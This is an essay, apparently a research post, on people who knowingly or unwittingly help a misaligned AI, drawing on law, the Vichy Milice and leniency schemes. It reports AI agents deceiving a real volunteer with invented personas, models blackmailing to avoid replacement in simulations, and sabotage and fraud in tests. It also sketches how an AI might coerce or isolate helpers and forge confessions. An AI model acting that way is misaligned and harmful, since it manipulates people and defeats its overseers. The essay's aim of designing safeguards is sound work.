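Krook works mostly from English law, in which a hired person's guilt depends on what they knew. Someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is an "innocent agent". In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, unaware of the poison, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. Similarly, a person who rents a van for an AI agent commits no crime if he has no idea that it is for a bank robbery. If the AI has told him about the robbery, he is guilty of helping. If he suspects and deliberately doesn't ask, a court may treat this wilful ignorance as knowledge.

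If the van driver knows about the crime, he can be guilty even if he thinks his client is human, and even though no court can convict the AI.

Krook says that people who assist a crime are generally not liable if it never takes place, unless they encouraged it. He relies on a Law Commission report from 2006, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 changed the law. Someone in England who knowingly assists a crime can now be guilty even if nobody commits it. A helper could therefore be compromised from his first knowing act, before the AI has harmed anyone.

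Innocent helpers may be frightened too. An agent could split a plan so that each person sees only one piece, which Krook compares to the isolated cells of a terrorist organisation. If the police can't trace the user who started the agent, they may be able to find only the people it hired, and Krook thinks the police would then have a strong incentive to hold those people responsible.

### What had happened by late 2026

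AI agents have tried to get help from real people by deceiving them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered this in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer on a public software project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If the volunteer had agreed, they would have helped the agent without knowing it.

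AISI had made this behaviour more likely by giving the agents internet access, switching off some of the developers' safety filters and, in some runs, accidentally leading agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its rules. It also isn't sure when the agents understood that the people were real. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that the agents hacked because people had asked them to, and that talk of "going rogue" hides those people's decisions. This fairly describes the hacking, but nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone, and some deceived people even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

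The evidence on blackmail comes from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic gave models a fictional scenario in which they could avoid being replaced by threatening to expose an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

Later Claude models behave better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes blackmail as one of several problems Anthropic had found in the Claude 4 family. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in testing. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) has since reported other failures in simulations, where frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

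The improvement on blackmail is probably real, but a perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it looks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The victims in these simulations were also fictional, so the results don't show how many real people would give in to blackmail.

Emotional attachment has already led people to campaign for a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. The company brought the old model back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. These customers were lawfully asking a company to keep a product, and doing so did not compromise them. Still, the protests show that many people can become attached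 to the same model at once, and may organise when its developer decides to withdraw it.

At least one person has openly taken an AI's side against its developer. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He published confidential conversations with it and said he had found it a lawyer. Nothing suggests that LaMDA was misaligned, so Lemoine wasn't a compromised helper in the sense used here, but Google did suspend and then dismiss him over his actions.

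Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, may have gone much further. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports on his father's lawsuit against Google, which alleges that the Gemini chatbot became a sort of spouse to him, told him that his father was a foreign asset and sent him on missions. According to the lawsuit, the missions were meant to "liberate" the chatbot (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). In September 2025 he went armed to a site near Miami airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a robot. No truck came, and he died by suicide a few days later.

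Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini had often said it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline. Even if all the allegations are true, there seems to have been no real operation for him to help with. The lawsuit also describes him as psychotic, so we can learn little from his behaviour about how a mentally healthy person would decide whether to continue.

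The same is true of Alex Taylor. Futurism's *Suicide By Bot* describes how he fell in love with "Juliet", a persona he found in ChatGPT, and came to believe OpenAI had killed her. He threatened the company's staff, and police shot him dead during a violent episode. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) notes that he had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

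By late 2026 there was no publicly known case of a person of sound mind knowingly helping a misaligned AI against its overseers. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the helper would want to keep it secret and the company might too. But it means nobody has yet been able to study the kind of person the predictions below are about.

### Most helpers will leave when the AI looks likely to lose

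Most miliciens around Toulouse resigned, hid or stayed behind instead of following the Germans. Many had reasons besides the war news, so expected defeat doesn't fully explain their choice.

If AI helpers behave similarly, the paid ones would probably be among the first to leave, since a losing AI may soon be unable to pay them. Blackmailed helpers would probably leave once they believed the threat would disappear with the AI. Helpers who are emotionally attached to the AI are the most likely to stay. Taylor became violent after he came to believe the persona he loved was dead, though his illness makes it risky to generalise from him.

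This prediction assumes that helpers know how the AI is doing. Miliciens could learn how the war was going from the BBC or their neighbours. A helper who relies on the AI for news might hear that it is doing well until it stops answering.

A case would count against the prediction if the AI was clearly losing, its knowing helpers had heard this from someone other than the AI and could safely stop, and more than half of them kept helping it.

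### Those who remain will be more dangerous as a group

Suppose an AI has 100 knowing helpers, 10 of whom would be willing to hurt someone. If 80 of the other 90 leave, half of the remaining 20 are willing to hurt someone, but there are still only 10 such people and nobody has changed. So selection by itself makes the average helper more dangerous without making the group more dangerous.

The Milice committed more violence in total as it shrank, but probably more because of its new weapons and powers than because members left. It was also taking in less committed recruits, so selection doesn't fully describe how its membership changed.

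The AI equivalent of Darnand's promotion would be giving more money, tools or access to the helpers who stay, which an AI with fewer people to choose from might well do. Departures could also remove people who had been restraining the others, as Villate, the Franc-Garde doctor, tried to do at Ferron. Overseers who see the number of helpers fall by 80% therefore can't infer that the danger has fallen by as much.

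The prediction would be wrong if the remaining helpers committed no more serious acts per person than the whole group had before, or if the worst offenders tended to leave first. Those offenders might do so, since people with the most to hide have a strong reason to disappear early. An AI's records might make this easier to check than it is for the Milice. If they showed what each helper did each month, investigators could tell whether individuals had become more extreme or the moderates had left.

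### Threats that treat all helpers alike will keep more of them in

The history supports this prediction less well than the first two. The BBC broadcast promises that every milicien would be shot, but hundreds of them resigned, some probably because of the threat.

Blanket threats seem to have discouraged surrender more than they discouraged quitting, judging by Dabadie's failed talks with the Resistance and the reactions to Pucheu's execution. The two SS units that changed sides had terms in place before they did so.

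So the prediction needs to be narrower. A threat that applies equally to everyone should keep people from leaving if they can't do so quietly. Among miliciens, mainly the well-known ones were in this position, but most of an AI's helpers could be if it has kept a record of what each of them did.

Krook proposes strict liability for people whom AI agents hire, where the risks are common knowledge. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a guilty mind. This would probably make people more careful about which jobs they accept. But someone who discovered halfway through a job what it was for would already have committed an offense, so they would have less reason to call the police.

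A fair test would compare two similar groups of helpers, one in a country with the same penalty for everyone and one in a country that punished minor help lightly. If the same share of each group stopped and came forward, the prediction would be wrong. It would also be wrong if the harsher country had fewer helpers to begin with and they stopped just as quickly.

### Some helpers who look loyal will be trapped

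The evidence for this is much better. The men at Ulm looked like the most loyal miliciens, but hardly any volunteered when Darnand asked for men to join the SS. Even among the SS men at Neustrelitz, about a third accepted Krukenberg's offer to stop fighting.

A blackmailed helper could look just like a convinced one, because he would do the same things and, if he thought the AI was reading his messages, probably say the same things too. An AI that knew he was wavering might ask him for more proof of loyalty, and giving it would make investigators think he was even more committed.

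The prediction that "some" helpers would accept a way out is easy to satisfy, so it needs a number. It would look wrong if overseers made a safe and believable offer to a large group of active helpers, the offer clearly reached them, and fewer than one in twenty accepted. This threshold is arbitrary, but it is well below the third who accepted at Neustrelitz. Helpers attached to the AI would be harder to count. Someone might refuse a safe way out because an AI had spent months persuading him that his family were his enemies, and people could reasonably disagree about whether he was loyal or trapped.

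### How an AI's position differs from Germany's

An AI may have far more information about its helpers than the Milice had about its men. Darvoy, the policeman who dropped out of the convoy, avoided arrest for over a year. But an AI could keep a record of every message and payment, so a helper who stopped quietly couldn't assume that nobody would find out.

An AI's records of what its helpers did make blackmail easier, but they also give a blackmailed helper a reason to want the AI destroyed, if he thinks the records would be destroyed with it. He might want this less if the AI had threatened to leave copies with someone else. If investigators obtained the records, and the AI hadn't falsified them, they could separate minor helpers from serious ones much better than the courts of 1944 could.

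A misaligned AI can also try to persuade each helper in private. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people. Human persuasion can still fail, and Darnand persuaded hardly anyone at Ulm. But he had to address his men together, and each could see that almost nobody else was volunteering. An AI could find out what mattered to each person, give each a different argument and tell all of them that the others were staying. This would be risky, because helpers who compared notes might stop believing anything it told them.

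Other differences should make an AI's helpers more likely to quit. Germany could house and feed the collaborators who fled with the Germans, which kept many of them there long after they had stopped expecting to win. An AI may have no territory and nowhere to shelter a helper. He will probably still be living at home, with a job and relatives who don't know he is helping it, and may be able to quit by no longer answering messages. He could still come to depend on the AI for money or company. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas to cut off contact with his father, which would have left him with fewer people to turn to.

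An AI's helpers may never meet each other, whereas many miliciens had relatives in the Milice and Fenet's men had come through Pomerania together. If Willemar was right that soldiers in Berlin fought when they had close ties and hid when they were anonymous, isolated helpers should give up sooner. They also wouldn't have to fear their comrades. But isolation could also keep them from quitting, because they wouldn't know that anyone else had left, while a milicien could see his colleagues resigning.

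The number of people needed may be the most important difference. The Milice couldn't take Glières with several hundred men. An AI might need only one person with the right access, and the agent in the AISI incident was trying to win the approval of a single volunteer. Even if the first prediction is right and 99 out of 100 helpers leave, that won't help much if the last one works in the right place. General patterns are also a poor guide to what any one person will do. Pontacq and Fournier had much the same beliefs, but Pontacq resigned and Fournier volunteered for the SS.

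An AI could also lose much faster than Germany did. Miliciens had more than a year to watch Germany losing, whereas AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert. If an AI loses that quickly, its helpers have no time to abandon it and can only decide whether to come forward afterwards.

Finally, helpers may be wrong about whom they are serving, whereas every milicien knew he was in the Milice. Someone who believes he is working for a criminal gang will think about the gang's prospects and its revenge. He wouldn't know that a public appeal to people who have helped a misaligned AI applied to him.

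### Could the comparison fail altogether?

A sceptic could say that these differences leave nothing to compare. The French collaborators were choosing between two human sides in a long public war, with armies, governments and neighbours watching. A typical helper of an AI might do one odd job for someone he has never met. We don't yet know of anyone who knowingly helped a misaligned AI, and Gavalas and Taylor were, by the accounts we have, severely ill. The Milice is also a single case, which people find interesting partly because it ended so dramatically. Someone could probably find a war to support either prediction, that an AI's helpers would stay loyal or that they would all run away.

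This objection is right about unwitting helpers. Someone who doesn't know what he has done doesn't face the choice the miliciens faced, so the history doesn't apply to him until he finds out.

It is less convincing about people who do know. The choice formula compares what a person can expect if he stops with what he can expect if he carries on, whether or not armies or territory are involved. A blackmailed engineer would face that comparison just as a milicien did. The history is still useful, even though the formula applies more widely. The formula with two options left out hiding, which many miliciens chose, and nobody could have worked out from it that some believers would leave early while some opportunists stayed.

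A lone helper, though, is probably more like a spy recruited by a foreign service through money or blackmail than a member of the Milice. Such a spy deals privately with one handler, has no comrades, and is sometimes wrong about which country he is working for. The Milice is a better comparison when an AI has many knowing helpers and the struggle lasts for months.

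## Giving compromised helpers a way out

Overseers would want an AI's helpers to stop and to come forward, because each may be the only person who knows what access he has given it. Most miliciens who left just went home. If a helper does the same and quietly stops answering messages, the AI keeps whatever it already has.

### What would make someone come forward

A way back is a believable chance to stop and get better treatment than the people who carry on. Four things seem to matter:

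- The helper has to know about the offer, and know that it applies to him.
- He has to believe it. Pucheu had a promise of safe passage, and the Free French shot him anyway.
- It has to be open early, before he has done anything terrible.
- Stopping has to leave him clearly better off than carrying on, once he counts his job, any lawsuits and the AI's revenge as well as his sentence.

The two SS units that changed sides had already taken part in massacres, so an offer can work even very late. But an earlier offer might have saved some of their victims.

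### Price-fixing cartels

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Its members are a bit like compromised helpers, since each has broken the law and would suffer for admitting it. Competition authorities have offered cartel members a way out for decades, and economists have studied the results closely.

The US Department of Justice first offered leniency in 1978, but few firms applied. In August 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began, and extended it to staff who cooperated. Miller (2009) tested the effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, using all the department's cartel charges over 20 years. If the new offer persuades firms to confess, cartel discoveries should jump when it starts. If fear that a partner will confess also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall.

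Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, reports that both happened, with discoveries rising immediately and then quickly falling back to their old level. Miller still found the rise after allowing for the state of the economy, the department's antitrust budget and the size of its fines.

The jump is good evidence that the offer made firms confess. The fall is harder to interpret, because nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden, and firms may have got better at hiding them. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that the stronger amnesty had no significant effect on when cartels broke up.

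The European results are more encouraging. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García et al., 2024) uses the European Union, which introduced leniency in 1996, and Spain, which introduced it in 2008, as comparisons for each other. Cartels caught soon after leniency began had lasted about twice as long as would be expected without it, while those caught later had lasted about half as long. This is what we would expect if leniency first exposed old cartels and then made new ones less stable, though we still can't tell from this how it affected cartels that nobody caught.

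A guarantee seems to work better than a vague promise. In February 2002 the European Commission began to guarantee full immunity to the first firm that brought it evidence before an investigation. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that before this change, someone had confessed ahead of the investigation in only 24% of detected cartels, and that the rate nearly tripled afterwards. In a 2025 case about car batteries, the firm with immunity avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

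But many firms still wait until they are in danger. Zhou counted 338 applications made to the Commission between 1996 and 2014, of which 54% came after an investigation opened, and cites an estimate of 80–90% for the United States. Firms were also more likely to confess after the Commission raided a different cartel that shared a member with theirs.

Lapenta thinks leniency depends on this fear of getting caught. Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, possibly because authorities had come to rely on confessions and were investigating less themselves. Another possible reason is that a firm with immunity from fines may still have to pay damages to its customers. France has recently received more applications. LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority publishes its third study on the leniency procedure* (2026) attributes this partly to faster handling and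 limits on damages, but those changes date from 2023 and applications had been rising since 2020.

Cartel members also fear each other. In a laboratory experiment, Le Coq, Spagnolo and their co-authors found that high fines deterred price-fixing even when the authority had no chance of detecting it by itself, apparently because people expected their partners to report them. An AI's helper wouldn't have this fear if they thought they were the only one, so overseers might benefit from announcing that there were others.

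### Italian terrorists and mafiosi

Italian laws of 1980 and 1982 offered shorter sentences to terrorists who gave evidence against their groups, even if they had killed. Patrizio Peci, a leader of the left-wing Red Brigades in Turin, began to talk soon after his arrest in February 1980, and the police arrested dozens of his comrades. The Red Brigades kidnapped and murdered his brother Roberto the following year. Informers probably contributed a lot to the group's quick decline after that, although the police had also become better organised and the group had lost much of its support because of its murders.

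In 1991 Italy passed a law that made a similar offer to mafiosi, with harsher sentences for those who stayed loyal and a programme to protect those who talked. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013), in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime*, report that few had informed before the law and more than a thousand did afterwards. They found signs that the programme improved prosecution and deterrence, and that it worked better where courts were more efficient.

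As in the cartel cases, mafiosi rarely came forward before they were under investigation. Some of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina, refused to cooperate despite several life sentences. The programme also did badly in Calabria, where the local mafia, the 'Ndrangheta, recruits through blood ties. At the end of 2008, the 'Ndrangheta accounted for only 95 of the people under protection.

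Family ties will rarely bind helpers to an AI, so most of them should be easier to win over than a Calabrian mafioso. Someone who loves the AI may be an exception, because he would see the offer of a shorter sentence as a reward for betraying it. Roberto Peci's murder also shows that leniency isn't enough for someone who fears revenge. A helper whom an AI had threatened would want protection for his family, his savings and his private messages.

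### Spies who want to stop

David Charney, an American psychiatrist who has interviewed captured spies, thinks many spies regret what they are doing but see no way out. In *The Challenges and a New Solution*, on his website NOIR4USA, he makes an argument much like the burned-bridges explanation. A spy expects severe punishment if he confesses, so he stays with the foreign service and does more damage every year.

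Charney wants the United States to set up a National Office of Intelligence Reconciliation, where spies could turn themselves in. According to American Thinker's *New Deal for Insider Spies Could Have Prevented Snowden Case* (2014), they would cooperate fully and accept penalties other than prison, but would go to jail if they broke the deal. Fox News' *The Foxhole* describes the office as a "well-advertised safe harbor". In NOIR4USA's *Benefits of the NOIR Concept*, Charney suggests that spies who were only thinking about the offer might start handing over less information.

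No government seems to have tried this, so there are no results to report. Charney's evidence also comes from imprisoned spies, who had an incentive to say they had felt trapped. But his plan suits a lone helper better than cartel leniency does, because it doesn't require partners who might confess first. It could also make a foreign service trust its agents less, since any of them might already have taken the offer. An AI would face the same problem with its helpers.

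### What whistleblower law covers

Employees of AI companies are well placed to notice a misaligned AI early, and some of them will have helped it by mistake. American law gives them some protection if they speak up.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for whistleblowers, because most of the leading AI developers are based in California. The section bars employers from punishing workers who report a breach of the law to the government or inside the company. It doesn't cover someone who reports a serious danger when no law has been broken.

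California partly filled this gap in September 2025 by enacting SB 53. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state and creates a hotline for the public (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

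The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further and apply across the United States, but it was still a bill in July 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. It covers current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger that their company has failed to deal with properly. Those whose employers retaliated could get their jobs back, with double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026) support the bill but point out that it leaves out employees of outside testing organisations and people who refuse an illegal order.

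All three measures limit what an employer can do to someone for reporting, but they don't give him immunity for what he did beforehand. An employer could still dismiss him for helping the AI if it could show that it would have done so even if he hadn't reported, and a prosecutor could still charge him. The measures therefore protect witnesses to the wrongdoing much better than participants in it.

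Aviation safety offers a better model for people who made a mistake themselves. Since 1975, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report errors to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim say the system has received more than two million reports. A railway version attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so copying the rules isn't enough if the industry doesn't want to take part.

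### Paying people to report

A bounty would pay people for reporting a dangerous AI project, instead of only protecting them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already does this for financial crime. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, say the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each.

The SEC can pay this much because each award is a share of the penalties it collects. An AI project might be very dangerous without breaking any rule that carries a fine, so a government or the AI companies would probably have to set money aside for bounties. The bounties would need to be large. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares.

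People who took part in a financial crime can claim an SEC whistleblower award, but not if a court convicts them of a related offence, and any penalties they themselves owe don't count towards the award. The SEC also doesn't promise them amnesty. A bounty for reporting a misaligned AI would need similar limits, because otherwise someone could help an AI in order to collect the bounty for reporting it. I think protection would matter more than money to most compromised helpers.

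### An engineer who gave an AI too much access

Suppose an engineer is behind on a project and gives an AI agent the password to a system it isn't supposed to use. A week later the agent asks him to let it copy files to an outside server, and adds that it would look bad if anyone found out he had shared the password. He can report everything, refuse but tell no one, or agree.

Keeping his job and his secret is worth 100 to him. If the company finds out on its own, he gets 10 if he refused the second request and 0 if he agreed. He thinks the chance of being found out this way is 40% if he refuses, because the AI might expose him, and 30% if he agrees, because it would help him hide what he has done. These numbers are made up, like the earlier ones.

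| Choice | Automatic dismissal and prosecution | Protected early reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 10 | 75 |
| Refuse and say nothing | 64 | 64 |
| Agree to the second request | 70 | 70 |

If the company dismisses and prosecutes everyone, reporting is his worst choice and agreeing is his best. Under protected early reporting, he keeps his job but loses his bonus and his access to sensitive systems for a year, an outcome worth 75 to him. Reporting is then his best choice. The AI's threat is also much less effective, because he can tell the company himself.

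This assumes that he trusts the company. If he thinks it might break its promise and leave him with 10, he needs to be about 92% sure that it won't before reporting beats agreeing. Better detection would greatly reduce how sure he needs to be. If he expected the company to find out 60% of the time whatever he did, refusing would be worth 46 and agreeing 40, so he would need to be only about 55% sure. Without protected reporting, though, better detection would only lead him to refuse and keep quiet, and the AI would still have the password.

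The company should also offer something to an engineer who has already agreed to the second request. If a late report is worth 40 to him, he should report once he thinks the chance of discovery is above 60%. The cartels behaved roughly this way. The offer should be well below 75, or he would lose nothing by waiting.

A company could adopt a rule like this without any new law, but the rule wouldn't bind prosecutors. The engineer might have broken both computer misuse and trade secrets laws with the same act, and he would want to know whether he'd be prosecuted under either before he said anything. For corruption and cartel cases, FREE Policy Briefs suggests a single place where people can report several offences and get leniency for all of them. The same arrangement would suit the engineer.

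### The case against leniency

Leniency could encourage the first offence. An engineer who knows he will be punished lightly if he confesses may be more careless with passwords. Similarly, in Acconcia and colleagues' model, leniency towards informers makes crime less risky for new recruits and so makes them cheaper to hire.

As with the Milice, a cut-off date would reduce this problem if overseers want to reach only people already helping an AI. Italy's 1982 law applied only to terrorist offences committed by the end of that January. A permanent scheme for employees can't have a cut-off date, so it needs to keep a real penalty, such as the engineer's lost bonus, and exclude anyone who helped the AI on purpose. Similarly, the aviation regulator waives a pilot's penalty only if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days.

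It seems a bad idea to give immunity only to the first helper who confesses, as competition authorities do with cartels. That would also limit the temptation, but each helper may have given the AI something different, and overseers would need to hear from all of them.

The objection on behalf of victims is harder to answer. In May 1980 Marco Barbone and other left-wing terrorists murdered the journalist Walter Tobagi in Milan. Barbone confessed after his arrest and named many others. In 1983 a court sentenced him to less than nine years and released him straight away, which outraged many Italians.

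A scheme can avoid some of this by giving full protection only to people who report before anyone gets hurt, and only a shorter sentence to those who report later. Helpers should still owe compensation. LexBlog notes a concern that exempting the first firm to report from damages could leave a cartel's victims with less. These rules would not have satisfied Tobagi's family if his killer had still been freed after three years. The best defence of such deals is that they prevent further murders, and this defence is much weaker when the informer has little to tell.

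Helpers may also think the offer is a trap. The European experience suggests that a written guarantee would help more than a promise to consider each case, and NASA's role suggests that someone other than the regulator should take the reports. A lawyer could describe the case without naming the client and get an answer before the client committed to anything. An AI could add to helpers' distrust by telling them that earlier informers had gone to prison. Overseers would have to publish what happened to those informers, and provide a phone number or an office that the AI can't monitor.

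This conflicts with the answers to the first two objections, because every exclusion gives a frightened person another reason to think the offer doesn't cover him. I would accept a few undeserved pardons in return for a rule that people can understand in a minute.

Finally, people may lie. *Strategic leniency* (2020) notes that firms can abuse cartel leniency by reporting a cartel that doesn't exist, in the hope that the authority will fine their rivals. In 1985 an Italian court sentenced the television presenter Enzo Tortora to ten years in prison because members of the Camorra, the Naples mafia, had falsely accused him of dealing drugs for them. An appeal court cleared him the next year.

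An AI could do this on a larger scale by sending in hundreds of invented confessions, or it could frame the engineer most likely to catch it. Overseers should therefore check each confession against computer records that the AI couldn't have altered, and never punish anyone on an informer's word alone. Anyone who lied should lose their immunity. An innocent person gains nothing from immunity but could lie to collect a bounty, so overseers should pay bounties only after confirming that the danger was real.
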